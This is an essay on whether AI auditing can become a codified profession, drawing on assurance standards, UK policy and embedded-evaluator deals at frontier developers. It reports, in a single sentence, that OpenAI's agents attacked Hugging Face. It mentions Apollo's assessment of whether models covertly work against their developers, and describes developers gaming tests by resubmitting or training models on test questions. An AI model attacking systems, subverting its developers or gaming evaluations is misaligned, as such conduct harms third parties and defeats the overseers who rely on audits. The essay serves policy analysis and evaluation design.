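# Whether AI Auditing Has a Codifiable Body of Knowledge

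## What it means to codify what AI auditors know

An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI system or its developer against stated claims or criteria, and ends in a reported conclusion. The practice is older than chatbots, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) gives the example of COMPAS, a program the American justice system used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS and reported bias against defendants of colour. Much of the recent demand for audits concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, and the damage they might do if criminals used them or through their own actions.

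Financial auditors study a settled literature, sit examinations on it and can lose their licences for ignoring it. Whether AI auditing could work the same way depends on how much of the work can be written down, and on what "codify" means, since people use the word for several different things.

### One claim and an outsider

Suppose a developer announces a new model and claims it cannot carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. A hospital group that wants to buy access, an insurer and a regulator would all like to know whether the claim is true. None of them can test the model, so they need an outsider to do it.

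The outsider's first difficulty is the wording of the claim. Before she tests anything, she has to fix what its terms mean, perhaps as follows:

- A "serious" attack takes administrator control of a company network that has ordinary, up-to-date defences.
- "Unaided" means that a person gives the opening instruction and nothing after it.
- "Cannot" means that fewer than one attempt in a hundred succeeds.
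- The "model" is the version that customers will receive, tested with its trained refusals removed, because a thief who stole it could remove them.

These are her criteria. Practitioners of assurance, the broader field that includes financial auditing, will not begin work without "suitable criteria", which must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The list above would be incomplete if an attacker could do serious harm by stealing patient records without gaining administrator control. It would not be neutral if the developer had proposed the one-in-a-hundred threshold after seeing its own results.

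Then she gathers evidence. The largest piece will probably come from an AI evaluation, which is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. She builds simulated company networks, connects the model to a harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test) and lets it try 300 times. It fails every time. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all 300 a little less than 5% of the time, so the result supports her criterion at the usual level of statistical confidence. It does not support "cannot" in the everyday sense. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time would fail all 300 attempts more than a fifth of the time, and an attacker who let that model try 500 times would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

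The count also holds only for those networks and that amount of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, further training or time. So besides running her own test, she reads the developer's test records and the results of its red-teaming, in which people probe a system for failures by acting as adversaries or careless users would. She interviews engineers and checks that the model she tested is the one on sale.

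Finally, she writes an opinion. She might conclude that the claim holds on the listed criteria for the version she tested, except that nobody examined attacks on industrial control systems. A reader at the hospital needs to know about that exception as much as about the 300 failures.

The 300 attempts are the evaluation. The developer could run them itself, and a university laboratory could publish them without reaching a conclusion about anyone's claim. The audit is the whole process from the claim to the reported conclusion, and some of its evidence doesn't come from testing the model. It is an assurance engagement if an independent practitioner gathers evidence on the claim in order to issue an opinion that others can rely on. The hospital, the insurer and the regulator will never see the logs. If the opinion turns out to be wrong, they will want to know whether the practitioner did her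 work properly, which requires a standard for judging her work as well as one for judging the model.

Real audits of frontier developers already have roughly this shape. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on the danger from models automating research and development. It published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on its process. At OpenAI, another outside evaluator, Apollo Research, has agreed to assess four claims about whether models could covertly work against their developers. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces the claims, one of which is "Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion." Apollo will have to decide what counts as strong, much as the invented auditor had to decide what counts as serious.

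### Guidance, examination and enforcement

An occupation's body of knowledge is the agreed set of concepts, methods and rules that its practitioners should know. Verma and colleagues, drawing on the accounting scholar Michael Power, treat auditing as depending partly on a knowledge base that institutions accept. They describe AI auditing as a new field that lacks the established tools, metrics, processes and expertise used to audit finance, healthcare or software. An examination tests whether a candidate has the body of knowledge. A standard of practice is a written rule for how to do the work, which others can use to judge a practitioner's conduct.

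In its weakest sense, codifying means writing guidance. For example, someone writes that evaluators should give the model proper tools, let it try many times and report the number of attempts. This guidance can be useful even if half the field disagrees with it, because those who disagree don't have to follow it.

Examining people on the text requires more, because an examiner must be able to mark an answer wrong and defend the mark to a candidate who complains. Suppose a question asks whether an auditor who has watched a model fail 300 times may report that it has no chance of success. The examiner can defend marking "yes" wrong, for the arithmetical reason above. But if the question is how many days of elicitation an auditor should complete before concluding that a model lacks an ability, one candidate might answer two and another forty, and both may have reasons. Unless the field has agreed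 on an answer, or at least a range, the examiner can only test whether candidates remember what some guide recommends.

Enforcement goes further, since a board or a court must be able to hold the auditor responsible for departing from a rule. Imagine that the auditor allowed two days for elicitation, and that six months after her favourable opinion the model breaks into a company's network. To discipline her, the board has to find that she broke a rule that existed at the time and that she could have followed. Being mistaken is not enough, because careful auditors are sometimes mistaken. The rule therefore has to be specific enough to distinguish poor work from bad luck, and some institution must have the power to apply it.

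A field may pass one of these tests and fail the next, as has already happened in AI evaluation. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard of "minimum operating conditions" with questions about evaluation conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, made an AEF-1 disclosure about its work on OpenAI's Astra model. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five, but SecureBio received four and reduced the scope of its work.

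The guidance here was precise enough for any reader to measure the shortfall. But evaluators adopt AEF-1 voluntarily, and the shortfall was followed by a disclosure rather than a penalty. It is also unclear who should be penalized. A standard of practice binds the practitioner, but OpenAI controlled access to the model, and an evaluator who is short of time can do little except narrow the work, disclose the limits or decline the job.

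The three senses do not have to be met in a fixed order either. A legislature could forbid auditors to own shares in the companies they audit, and a court could enforce the ban, without any agreement about how to test a model. The rules on shareholdings, reporting attempts and days of elicitation may therefore differ in whether they are ready to be codified.

### The promises of September 2026

Developers have begun to promise audits in public. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published by Anthropic, defines embedded evaluators as outsiders who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, follow models through training and speak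 directly to staff. Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in capacity for this work over five years.

On September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company agrees to maintain technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside examiner and a board committee that receives the reports. The examiner, "an independent external auditor or evaluator", assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, but the companies are to meet regularly to establish standards.

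The "or" in that phrase matters. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that technical evaluators understand model behaviour and attack scenarios, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, internal controls and supporting evidence. Neither background, she argued, qualifies a person to assess everything. She added that the accord leaves open who may do the work and what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. The firm Desai runs sells accredited AI assurance and would presumably benefit from stricter entry rules, but her reading of the accord fits Business Standard's account.

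The arrangements that followed support her view. On October 15 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits, and that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic is also developing two lower tiers of access, and SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators need approval to publish.

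OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its own assessors on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Apollo will have a team of six at the company for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week exercise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and that it selects which staff Apollo may speak to. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.

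Several researchers told NPR that this fell well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. The claim about standards is convenient for OpenAI, since nobody can show that a company has breached a standard that does not exist, but others in the field have said the same. Anthropic had written in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and evaluators had told NPR much the same about outside evaluation in general.

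Several groups are now trying to fill the gap. In September, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). METR's October proposal asked developers for private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter in favour of standards for evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, and California has legislated on the subject. So far, though, the companies' own arrangements rest on guidance and private agreements. Much of that writing concerns access and publication, with less on how an auditor should form an opinion from 300 failed attempts.

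### Where the disagreement lies

Many people think it is too early to codify that last step. They consider the methods of AI evaluation too immature, contested and short-lived, and think an examination or a binding standard would give those methods undeserved authority.

Others answer that this confuses the tests with the audit. Tests on simulated networks will go out of date, but auditors will still need to fix criteria in advance, stay independent and state exceptions, and a profession can write those duties down now. Others note that earlier professions wrote standards while their science was still unsettled and revised them afterwards, and argue that waiting for a settled science reverses the usual order. A third view is that the central skills of a good evaluator are tacit, meaning that she uses them but cannot fully put them into words. If so, more research would not make the field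 examinable, and apprenticeship might work better than a syllabus.

These positions differ on facts as well as in temperament. The objection that the field is too immature is stronger if evaluations often fail to measure what they claim to measure, or if methods become obsolete within months. The reply that auditing is distinct from testing holds only if existing audit standards and exams contain something useful to someone auditing a frontier model. The argument from other professions requires an organization that can revise a standard before it misleads people. Nearly every position is affected by whether competent auditors would reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, and the question is most awkward for those who believe in tacit skill. If experienced evaluators agree but cannot explain why, they probably know something a textbook would miss, but if they disagree, it is harder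 to tell tacit knowledge from confident guessing.

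## The case that AI evaluation is too immature to codify

People usually make this objection in a sentence or two, which hides how many claims it contains. Spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Tests of AI systems do not reliably measure the properties that an auditor has to report on.
2. Competent evaluators disagree about how to test.
3. Methods go out of date within months or a few years.
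4. An examination or a standard presents its contents as something competent practitioners agree on, and will go on agreeing on for a while.
5. So an examination or standard written now would certify a consensus that does not exist.

The first three premises are factual claims about AI evaluation, and each raises a different problem for codification. If tests measure the wrong thing, evaluators might still agree on a method, and a standard would record their shared mistake. If evaluators disagree, whoever writes the standard has to pick a side. If methods expire, a standard could be right when it came out and wrong a year later. Only disagreement leads directly to the conclusion as worded. Poor measurement and short-lived methods are better read as reasons why any consensus the field reached might not be worth certifying.

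The fourth premise gets less attention but is plausible for formal standards. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) defines a standard as a document "developed through consensus and approved by an established body", so a body that issues one claims that there is agreement, even if unintentionally. An examiner makes a similar claim when marking an answer wrong.

Groves and her co-authors, who work at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, also found some of the disagreement that the objection assumes. They interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance, model evaluation, standards bodies or training. The interviewees broadly agreed on the purpose of the work and on three areas an assurance professional should know: technical matters, law and risk management. They disagreed about how to apply this knowledge in practice and how much of each area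 a practitioner needs. Some also felt that standards narrow what an assurance provider looks at. Fifteen interviews can't show how common these views are, and disagreement about a job description is weaker evidence than two auditors reaching opposite conclusions about one model. Still, someone writing an examination would need the details the interviewees disagreed about.

### The British government's version

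The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology holds a moderate form of the objection. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers three ways to raise the quality of a market it estimates at more than 524 companies. The government could support certifying or registering individual practitioners, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting the firms that employ them.

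DSIT thought that certifying or registering people had the greatest near-term potential, but it held off on setting up a regulated industry body and a professional standard, saying that doing so immediately "may be premature". One reason was that professional certification depends on qualifications and training, and little of either exists for AI assurance. Another was that nobody has settled the boundaries between the new profession and data science, cybersecurity or data privacy.

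Certifying a process would mean giving a quality mark to, for example, a firm's procedure for bias audits. DSIT's warning about this is the one closest to the numbered argument. It wrote that best practices and the technical standards that encode them are still emerging, and that certification "may risk inferring consensus where it does not exist" ("inferring" presumably means "implying"). A certificate is also static, so a firm that holds one would find it harder to change its service as practice improved. There were practical objections too. Assurance firms often combine several processes differently for each client, and certification is slow and expensive.

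Under accreditation, UKAS, the national accreditation service, would check that a firm can carry out testing, inspection or certification competently and impartially. DSIT found that assurance firms offer too many different services for one general set of requirements, and that few standards exist to accredit them against. It suggested certifying firms' management systems as the most feasible step. That would show that a firm runs itself consistently, but not that its tests are good.

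DSIT applied its warning about consensus to processes, not to people. It seems to have believed that a profession could form around unsettled methods, starting with ethics and skills. Its research with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, gives some idea of what members of that profession would need to know. Every audit role requires knowledge of risks and mitigations, legal and ethical compliance, and the sector in which the system operates. Technical assessment roles also require a deeper understanding of complex AI systems.

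In its roadmap, DSIT is also less pessimistic about auditing than about assurance in general. It calls auditing "relatively mature" beside other parts of the market and a useful starting point for professional certification. This is somewhat at odds with the Turing research, which found no clear route into AI auditing, and found that firms train auditors in-house partly because the available courses have little practical use. The two findings are compatible if DSIT meant only that auditing is more mature than the rest of the market. DSIT also counts governance reviews and bias tests as auditing, and experience with those doesn't teach anyone how to establish that a frontier model cannot break into a company network.

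### What the roadmap has produced

The roadmap promised a consortium that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of skills and competencies, and a map of the information that assurance providers need from clients. The consortium began work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it, and the government has convened it for an initial year. Its members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI and grow UK assurance market*.

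The consortium's plan has grown since the roadmap. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, it now has five workstreams, including new ones on data standards and, in the longer term, building the profession. The code of ethics now comes with a registration process, because BCS thinks practitioners will likely show that they follow the code by joining a professional register. Whether the profession should eventually rest on certification or registration is still an open question for the fifth workstream. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the trade association techUK, which leads the consortium's industry advisory group, again names AI auditing as the likely place for certification to start.

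Progress by late 2026 was modest. techUK's *One year on* (2026), the invitation to a stocktaking event on 28 September, described the code, the skills framework and the information map as "underway" and said the sector still had no agreed competency framework or professional body. At the start of December, techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* described the consortium as "driving work on the profession" and mentioned no finished code, framework or register. The consortium was then only about halfway through its year, so it had not missed a deadline.

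None of this settles whether the objection is right, since the nine months taken to convene a committee could reflect ordinary government delay. But the first-year products are informative, because none of them covers how to test a model. A separate Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory is responsible for the measurement problem. DSIT and its partners have in effect accepted the objection for test methods and gone ahead with the rest.

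Other organisations did not wait for them. On 30 September the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, published its own account of the roles, skills and knowledge the field needs. Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework* introduces the account, which concerns people who govern AI inside organisations more than people who audit it. Two weeks later BSI, a member of the consortium, launched three assessment schemes. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes one that tests language-model applications for correctness, factual consistency and toxicity. Another uses published risk-management frameworks to assess how well a company manages the risks of an AI product. A company that succeeds in the risk assessment receives a certificate and the BSI "Mark of Trust", whereas customers of the language-model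 test receive a report evaluating the results.

### Two responses to the same gaps

Some of the people who most want a profession describe the field much as its critics do. Participants in a workshop on AI auditing in Seville in June 2025 signed a declaration that lists five gaps in current practice. In A-LIGN's *The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* (2025), these are:

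- inconsistent terms and definitions
- undefined boundaries of scope
- missing professional standards
- limited agreement on the qualifications an auditor needs
- "an absence of consensus methods, metrics, benchmarks, and auditing procedures"

The last item supports the case against codification, but the signatories conclude that they should build a profession, beginning with "minimum viable audit" frameworks that they will define and test for different uses. They also predict, without giving evidence, that general commitments to AI safety "will fail to identify and mitigate the many risks of AI" unless there is an established profession. Many of them presumably stand to gain from a recognised profession. A-LIGN, the audit firm that published the text, has a vice president who leads the group behind the Audit Body of Knowledge of the IAAA, an association of algorithmic auditors. That interest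 is a reason to discount the prediction, but it makes the list of gaps more believable, because auditors do not usually profit from saying that their field lacks agreed methods.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that creating auditing standards is "actively harmful" because it multiplies inconsistent standards that nobody heeds, in a field that changes too quickly for them. The journal version (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) is slightly softer, saying that current approaches "can be" harmful. Their example is ChatGPT. In under a year, OpenAI replaced its underlying model, then let it accept images, then let it generate them, and the move to reasoning models followed. They think a standard written for the product as first released would have been useless by the end of 2023, and that any standard produced today is unlikely to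 be sufficient in a year.

They object to static standards and propose a permanent board that would keep revising the rules for auditors. They and the Seville signatories disagree about what kind of institution to build, but neither group thinks the field should do nothing until its science matures.

### How codifying too early could do harm

DSIT and Manheim and colleagues both describe the harm that comes when a standard freezes the methods it contains. A rule written in late 2022, for example, might have told auditors to assess a chatbot by scoring its answers to a fixed set of questions. In early 2023 programmers released AutoGPT, which used several instances of a language model to pursue multi-step plans. Manheim and colleagues note that no internal audit had tested for this, because people had assumed that a model which only produced text could not do it. Even if an auditor had spotted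 the problem within weeks, she would still have had to spend her time on the fixed questions, because the rule required them and the client was paying for compliance. Evaluators may get very little time, and SecureBio received only four days with OpenAI's model.

A test that stays the same also becomes less reliable over time. Once its questions are public, they can enter a model's training data, and Manheim and colleagues add that training on similar questions may be enough to let a model "study for the test". The more widely rules require a test, the more a developer gains from preparing a model to pass it.

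This leads to box-ticking, in which both sides satisfy the rule but lose sight of its purpose. Manheim and colleagues cite Shorrock's Law of Limits, which holds that people tend to treat a limit as a target. If a standard permits a risk score of up to 10 and each further reduction costs money, a developer has a reason to stop at 9.9. The developer may also use the audit to find out which failures to patch, which makes the audit part of product development instead of a check on the product.

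In the earlier example, a model that really succeeds 1% of the time had about a 5% chance of passing the auditor's 300-attempt test by luck. Now suppose the developer may make a small change and resubmit, and that its changes have no effect. Over ten submissions, the model has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. If the standard requires only one pass, that is enough to meet it, and a reader who sees only the final certificate cannot tell this model from a safe one.

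A weak standard could also give an auditor legal cover. The auditor in the earlier example allowed two days for elicitation, and the model she approved later broke into a company's network. With no rule about elicitation, an injured customer could call other evaluators to testify that two days was careless for a model of that kind. If a standard of practice had set two days as the minimum, her lawyer would cite it in her defence. Complying with a professional standard is not always a complete defence in court, but it usually helps, and a disciplinary board that wrote the standard would find it very hard to punish her for meeting it. This harm is more of a forecast than the others. Manheim and colleagues support it only indirectly, by warning that internal audits without outside input can easily become "safety-washing", the appearance of safety work without the substance.

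A standard also keeps some people out. DSIT's evidence for this comes from cybersecurity, where firms can have products certified under an international scheme called the Common Criteria. In a 2021 survey, certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. A large consultancy can bear the delay and expense more easily than a group of six researchers with a new way of testing for deception. An entry examination might exclude individuals in the same way. Machine-learning researchers might fail the parts on internal control if accountants and IT auditors wrote it, and accountants and auditors might fail the technical parts if researchers wrote it. Groves and colleagues recommend modular certification with separate tracks, since a practitioner who works on finance needs different competencies from one who works on social media. Tracks would help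 specialists in established areas more than someone whose specialism is too new to have a track, and that person may be the most likely to notice that an approved method has stopped working.

### The cost of waiting

Those who favour standards often answer that "it moves too fast" is an excuse. They are partly questioning developers' motives, since the lack of standards suits them, as it suited OpenAI when researchers criticised its assessment programme. But the claim may be true even if it is convenient for developers.

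A better version of the reply is that evaluation methods may never mature enough to meet the objection's condition while the technology matters most, because AI development shows little sign of slowing enough for them to settle. Manheim and colleagues, though hostile to static standards, make a similar argument about risks. They say that an evaluator who waits for proof that criminals are using a model for mass targeted phishing before testing for it has a "reactive and ultimately ineffective process". They were discussing which dangers to test for, not when to write standards, but the reasoning carries over fairly well. The speed of the field is a much better argument for standards that can be revised quickly than for having no standards.

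The lack of standards is also causing problems now. DSIT reported that the quality of AI assurance sold in Britain is unclear, that buyers struggle to judge the existing certifications, and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issues any of them. It cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Meanwhile, customers are buying assurance. According to techUK, investors ask for assurance evidence before they invest, insurers consider it when deciding what to cover, and procurement teams increasingly write AI governance into contracts.

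Whether a bad standard is worse than none depends on how readers treat audits when no standard exists. If the hospital group in the earlier example knows that AI audits follow no agreed rules, it may be suspicious of a favourable opinion and ask for the details. A bad standard would then replace healthy doubt with false confidence. But if the group would trust any confident report from a reputable firm, it already has false confidence, and even a crude minimum standard would improve matters. The little evidence available points towards the second possibility. BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. BSI sells such validation, and people's survey answers may not match how they treat an actual report. Still, the finding suggests that people trust independent validation before anyone has agreed what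 it should involve.

### Which kinds of codification the objection reaches

The immaturity objection mostly does not apply to guidance. A guide to elicitation can describe two rival methods, record that evaluators disagree, and carry a date, so it need not claim a consensus. Guidance can still cause trouble when a procurement team copies a voluntary guide into a contract, because the supplier then has to follow it, although nobody who wrote the guide thought it was ready to be a requirement.

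The objection that AI evaluation is too immature to codify applies to exam questions about testing that have one official answer when the field has several, such as how many days to spend on elicitation. An examiner could avoid the objection by asking only about statistics and rules such as the one on shareholdings, but at present that exam might cover too little for someone who has to judge frontier models.

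The objection is strongest against enforcing a test method. A board can justify disciplining an auditor for using the wrong test only if the required test was right, her competent peers knew it, and it was still right when she did the work. Each factual premise casts doubt on one of those conditions. The objection is much weaker against rules about conduct. A duty to report every submission would have revealed the developer's ten attempts, and the board could enforce it without deciding whether the simulated networks resembled real ones. The UK consortium could include such a duty in its code of ethics and register. If practitioners can be removed from the register, an auditor could be struck off for hiding nine failures even if her colleagues still disagreed about which test she should have run.

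## The case that audit method stays stable while tests change

A duty to report every submission is a rule about how to audit, and an auditor could follow it whatever test she ran. Some people in auditing think most of what an auditor needs to know applies across tests in the same way.

In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026), Shea Brown of the algorithm-auditing firm BABL AI argues that accountants have spent decades on the rules for assurance, and that AI auditors who write their own rules on independence, evidence and reporting risk producing weaker ones. He thinks the real gap is in what to assess AI systems against, and how. An Accounting Today column, *AI cannot audit itself, and the profession knows why*, similarly asks accountants to apply "existing standards" to "a new instrument". The columnist writes that an auditor must be independent, have unrestricted access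 to records, and apply a standard set by someone outside the company, and thinks AI developers currently fail on all three counts.

BABL AI sells audits and trains auditors, and the column is written for accountants, so both sources have an interest in the claim. But the rules are public, so anyone can check it. The main text is IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board wrote for assurance on anything other than historical financial information, such as sustainability reports or compliance with a law. A practitioner who isn't an accountant can use it if her ethical rules and her firm's quality controls are at least as demanding as those for accountants. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) keeps the same order, from criteria through conclusion to report.

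Management system audits, for which ISO 19011 gives the international guidance, check whether an organisation runs itself as a standard requires. Brown points out that a company can have excellent governance documents and still deploy a biased hiring model. The same limit applies to certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, whose certifiers must follow ISO/IEC 42006. The developer's claim about cyberattacks concerns a model rather than a management system, so ISAE 3000 fits it better.

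### Accepting the work

Suppose the developer in the earlier example asks the auditor for an opinion on its claim about cyberattacks. The IAASB lets her accept only if she has no reason to doubt her independence and her team together has the necessary competence. She must also expect to get the evidence she needs and have suitable criteria that her readers can see. If the developer restricts her work so much that she expects not to reach a conclusion, she must not accept it as an assurance engagement unless the law requires her to.

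The IAASB also suggests that an assurance practitioner seek the client's agreement, at the start, to unrestricted access to the people she needs to question. Under the terms that Mother Jones reported for Apollo, OpenAI picks the interviewees. A practitioner offered those terms would have to decide before signing whether she could still get enough evidence. Even that decision requires technical knowledge, because only someone who has tested models can judge whether four days with a model is too few.

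If an auditor accepts an engagement that promises a higher level of assurance and then can't gather the evidence for it, the IAASB does not consider that a valid reason to switch to a lower level.

Much of the accountants' code of ethics deals with independence, and it groups the threats to independence under self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. An auditor with shares in the developer has a self-interest problem. If her firm built the simulated networks that the developer used in training, she would be reviewing her own firm's work. Embedded evaluators, who now spend months inside a company, are exposed to familiarity. Understanding these threats doesn't take much knowledge of AI, and Brown's position is most convincing on independence.

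### Criteria and materiality

The IAASB defines the five properties that suitable criteria must have, and the auditor's list from the earlier example could lack any of them.

| Property | What IAASB requires | How the cyberattack criteria could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps its intended users decide | The hospital's network is nothing like the simulated ones |
| Completeness | The criteria omit nothing likely to affect users' decisions | They cover company networks, but the regulator is worried about power stations |
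| Reliability | Different practitioners get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | "Ordinary" defences allow two auditors to build networks of very different difficulty |
| Neutrality | The result is free from bias | The developer picked the kind of network its model was worst at attacking |
| Understandability | Intended users can understand the result | A manager reads a 1% success rate per attempt as a 1% chance of ever suffering a break-in |

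An accountant could ask all five questions about any AI system, but she would struggle to answer the one on reliability without having built such systems. The IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if they come from law, or from a recognised body with a transparent process, unless something indicates otherwise. Brown says that most criteria for AI are written for a single engagement, so the auditor must establish that they are suitable.

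Next the auditor has to decide which errors matter. IAASB calls a misstatement material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the people relying on the report. Suppose the model now succeeds in one of its 300 attempts. That rate, 0.33%, is well under the 1% limit, and the developer will say the claim stands. In a similar case in IAASB's guidance on limited assurance, the criteria permit a 10% error rate and the auditor finds 9%. She may need to do more work because the result is so close to the limit.

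How much more testing she needs is a statistical question. A model that really succeeds 1% of the time would succeed no more than once in 300 attempts about 20% of the time, so one success in 300 is much weaker evidence of a rate below 1% than none. To bring that 20% down to the usual 5%, she needs 473 attempts with at most one success. But if she adds the extra 173 only because she has seen a success, the model gets a second chance to pass, and a model at exactly 1% will pass about 7.5% of the time. She should have fixed the rule for extending the test before she started. ISAE 3000 requires her to consider further work but doesn't provide the statistics.

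### Evidence and specialists

The IAASB lists ways of gathering evidence, including inspecting records, observing work, repeating calculations and procedures, and questioning staff. The auditor must weigh evidence that contradicts the claim as well as evidence that supports it. She also asks the developer to confirm in writing that it has given her everything relevant, although that statement cannot replace other evidence. Her file must be clear enough for an experienced practitioner with no connection to the job to understand what she did and why.

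The list would be just as useful to someone auditing a sustainability report, but applying it to a model is harder. If 40 of the 300 attempts ended because the harness crashed before the model did anything, the summary would still show 300 failures. An engineer who read the logs would count only 260 attempts. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail 260 times in a row about 7% of the time, so the evidence would no longer be sufficient. A conscientious auditor without technical training would know to inspect the logs, but might still miss the crashes.

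She could hire the engineer, but under IAASB's rules she would keep sole responsibility for the conclusion. She must assess the specialist's competence and objectivity, understand the field well enough to agree the scope, and judge whether the finished work is adequate. IAASB also suggests she consider whether the specialist's methods are generally accepted in the specialist's own field. She could usually find this out for an actuary. For someone who specialises in drawing out a model's hacking ability, there may be no accepted method to compare with, in which case the objection that the field is immature also applies to the specialist's report.

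### The opinion

The auditor can give an unmodified conclusion or one of three modified ones. In a qualified conclusion, she accepts the claim "except for" some matter, such as the industrial control systems that nobody examined. In an adverse conclusion, she rejects the claim. In a disclaimer, she declines to conclude because she lacks enough evidence.

She also works to one of two levels. For reasonable assurance, she does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and gives a positive opinion that the model met the criteria. For limited assurance, she does less, and reports only whether anything came to her attention that makes her believe the claim is materially wrong. IAASB requires a limited-assurance report to state that the assurance is substantially lower. An auditor who spent only an afternoon with the model might accurately report that nothing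 came to her attention, but IAASB requires enough work for the result to be meaningful.

Her duties mostly end on the date of the report. She need not keep testing, but she may have to act if she later learns a fact that would have changed her conclusion. Suppose that two months later someone finds a prompt with which the same model breaks in one time in ten. The weights have not changed, so the weakness was arguably there all along. The IAASB's guidance on later events covers the accuracy of a statistical return at a point in time, which is little help with a model whose known abilities grow as people learn to use it.

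### When the yardstick is unsound

The criteria test creates a difficulty for those who rely on it, because an auditor must not accept work as an assurance engagement if the criteria are unsuitable. If she finds out after accepting, she has to consider withdrawing, and if she stays she cannot give a clean conclusion. Limited assurance does not help, because the IAASB holds that criteria unsuitable for one level of assurance are unsuitable for the other. So an auditor who follows the stable method in a field without suitable criteria will often be unable to give a favourable opinion. This prevents a misleading opinion, but the hospital still does not know whether the model can break into its network.

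Brown accepts most of this and calls criteria "the central problem". His main evidence that the method works for algorithms comes from the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms. The European Commission benchmarked the audit method to ISAE 3000 and asked for reasonable assurance. By his account, the audits worked well for checking whether a platform had a risk process, kept documents and followed its own policies. Criteria for how the algorithms behaved were largely absent, and each audit firm developed its own. Brown had lobbied the Commission to use ISAE 3000, so he is not a neutral judge of its success, but he is more credible about the gap. If every firm writes its own criteria, there is little reason to expect two firms to agree about the same platform, and consistency between practitioners is what the IAASB means by reliability.

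Others had noticed the gap by 2023, when participants at a roundtable held by ICAEW, an accountancy institute, heard that nobody was yet carrying out end-to-end assurance of an AI system. A legal expert there said that existing standards described outcomes but not the technical means of achieving them. The Accounting Today columnist also concedes that AI has no equivalent of the accounting rules that companies report under, so the column's third condition, an outside standard, is not met. In April 2026 Virginia's legislature asked a commission to study independent verification of AI, including whether measurable metrics for risk exist. Brown thinks the commission's questions match ISAE 3000 almost one-for-one. ISAE 3000 shows where a metric would go but doesn't provide one, so the commission will have to look elsewhere.

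The auditor could narrow the claim. The IAASB allows an engagement on one aspect of a subject if suitable criteria exist for that aspect, so she might give an opinion that the model failed 300 attempts on these particular networks, with this harness and this much elicitation. Two auditors would probably agree about that. But the narrower claim is less relevant even though it is more reliable, because the hospital wanted to know about attackers on its own network. If she narrows it far enough, she may as well report the facts without a conclusion, as accountants already do in an agreed-upon procedures engagement. For some AI tests, this may be the most honest kind of report available today.

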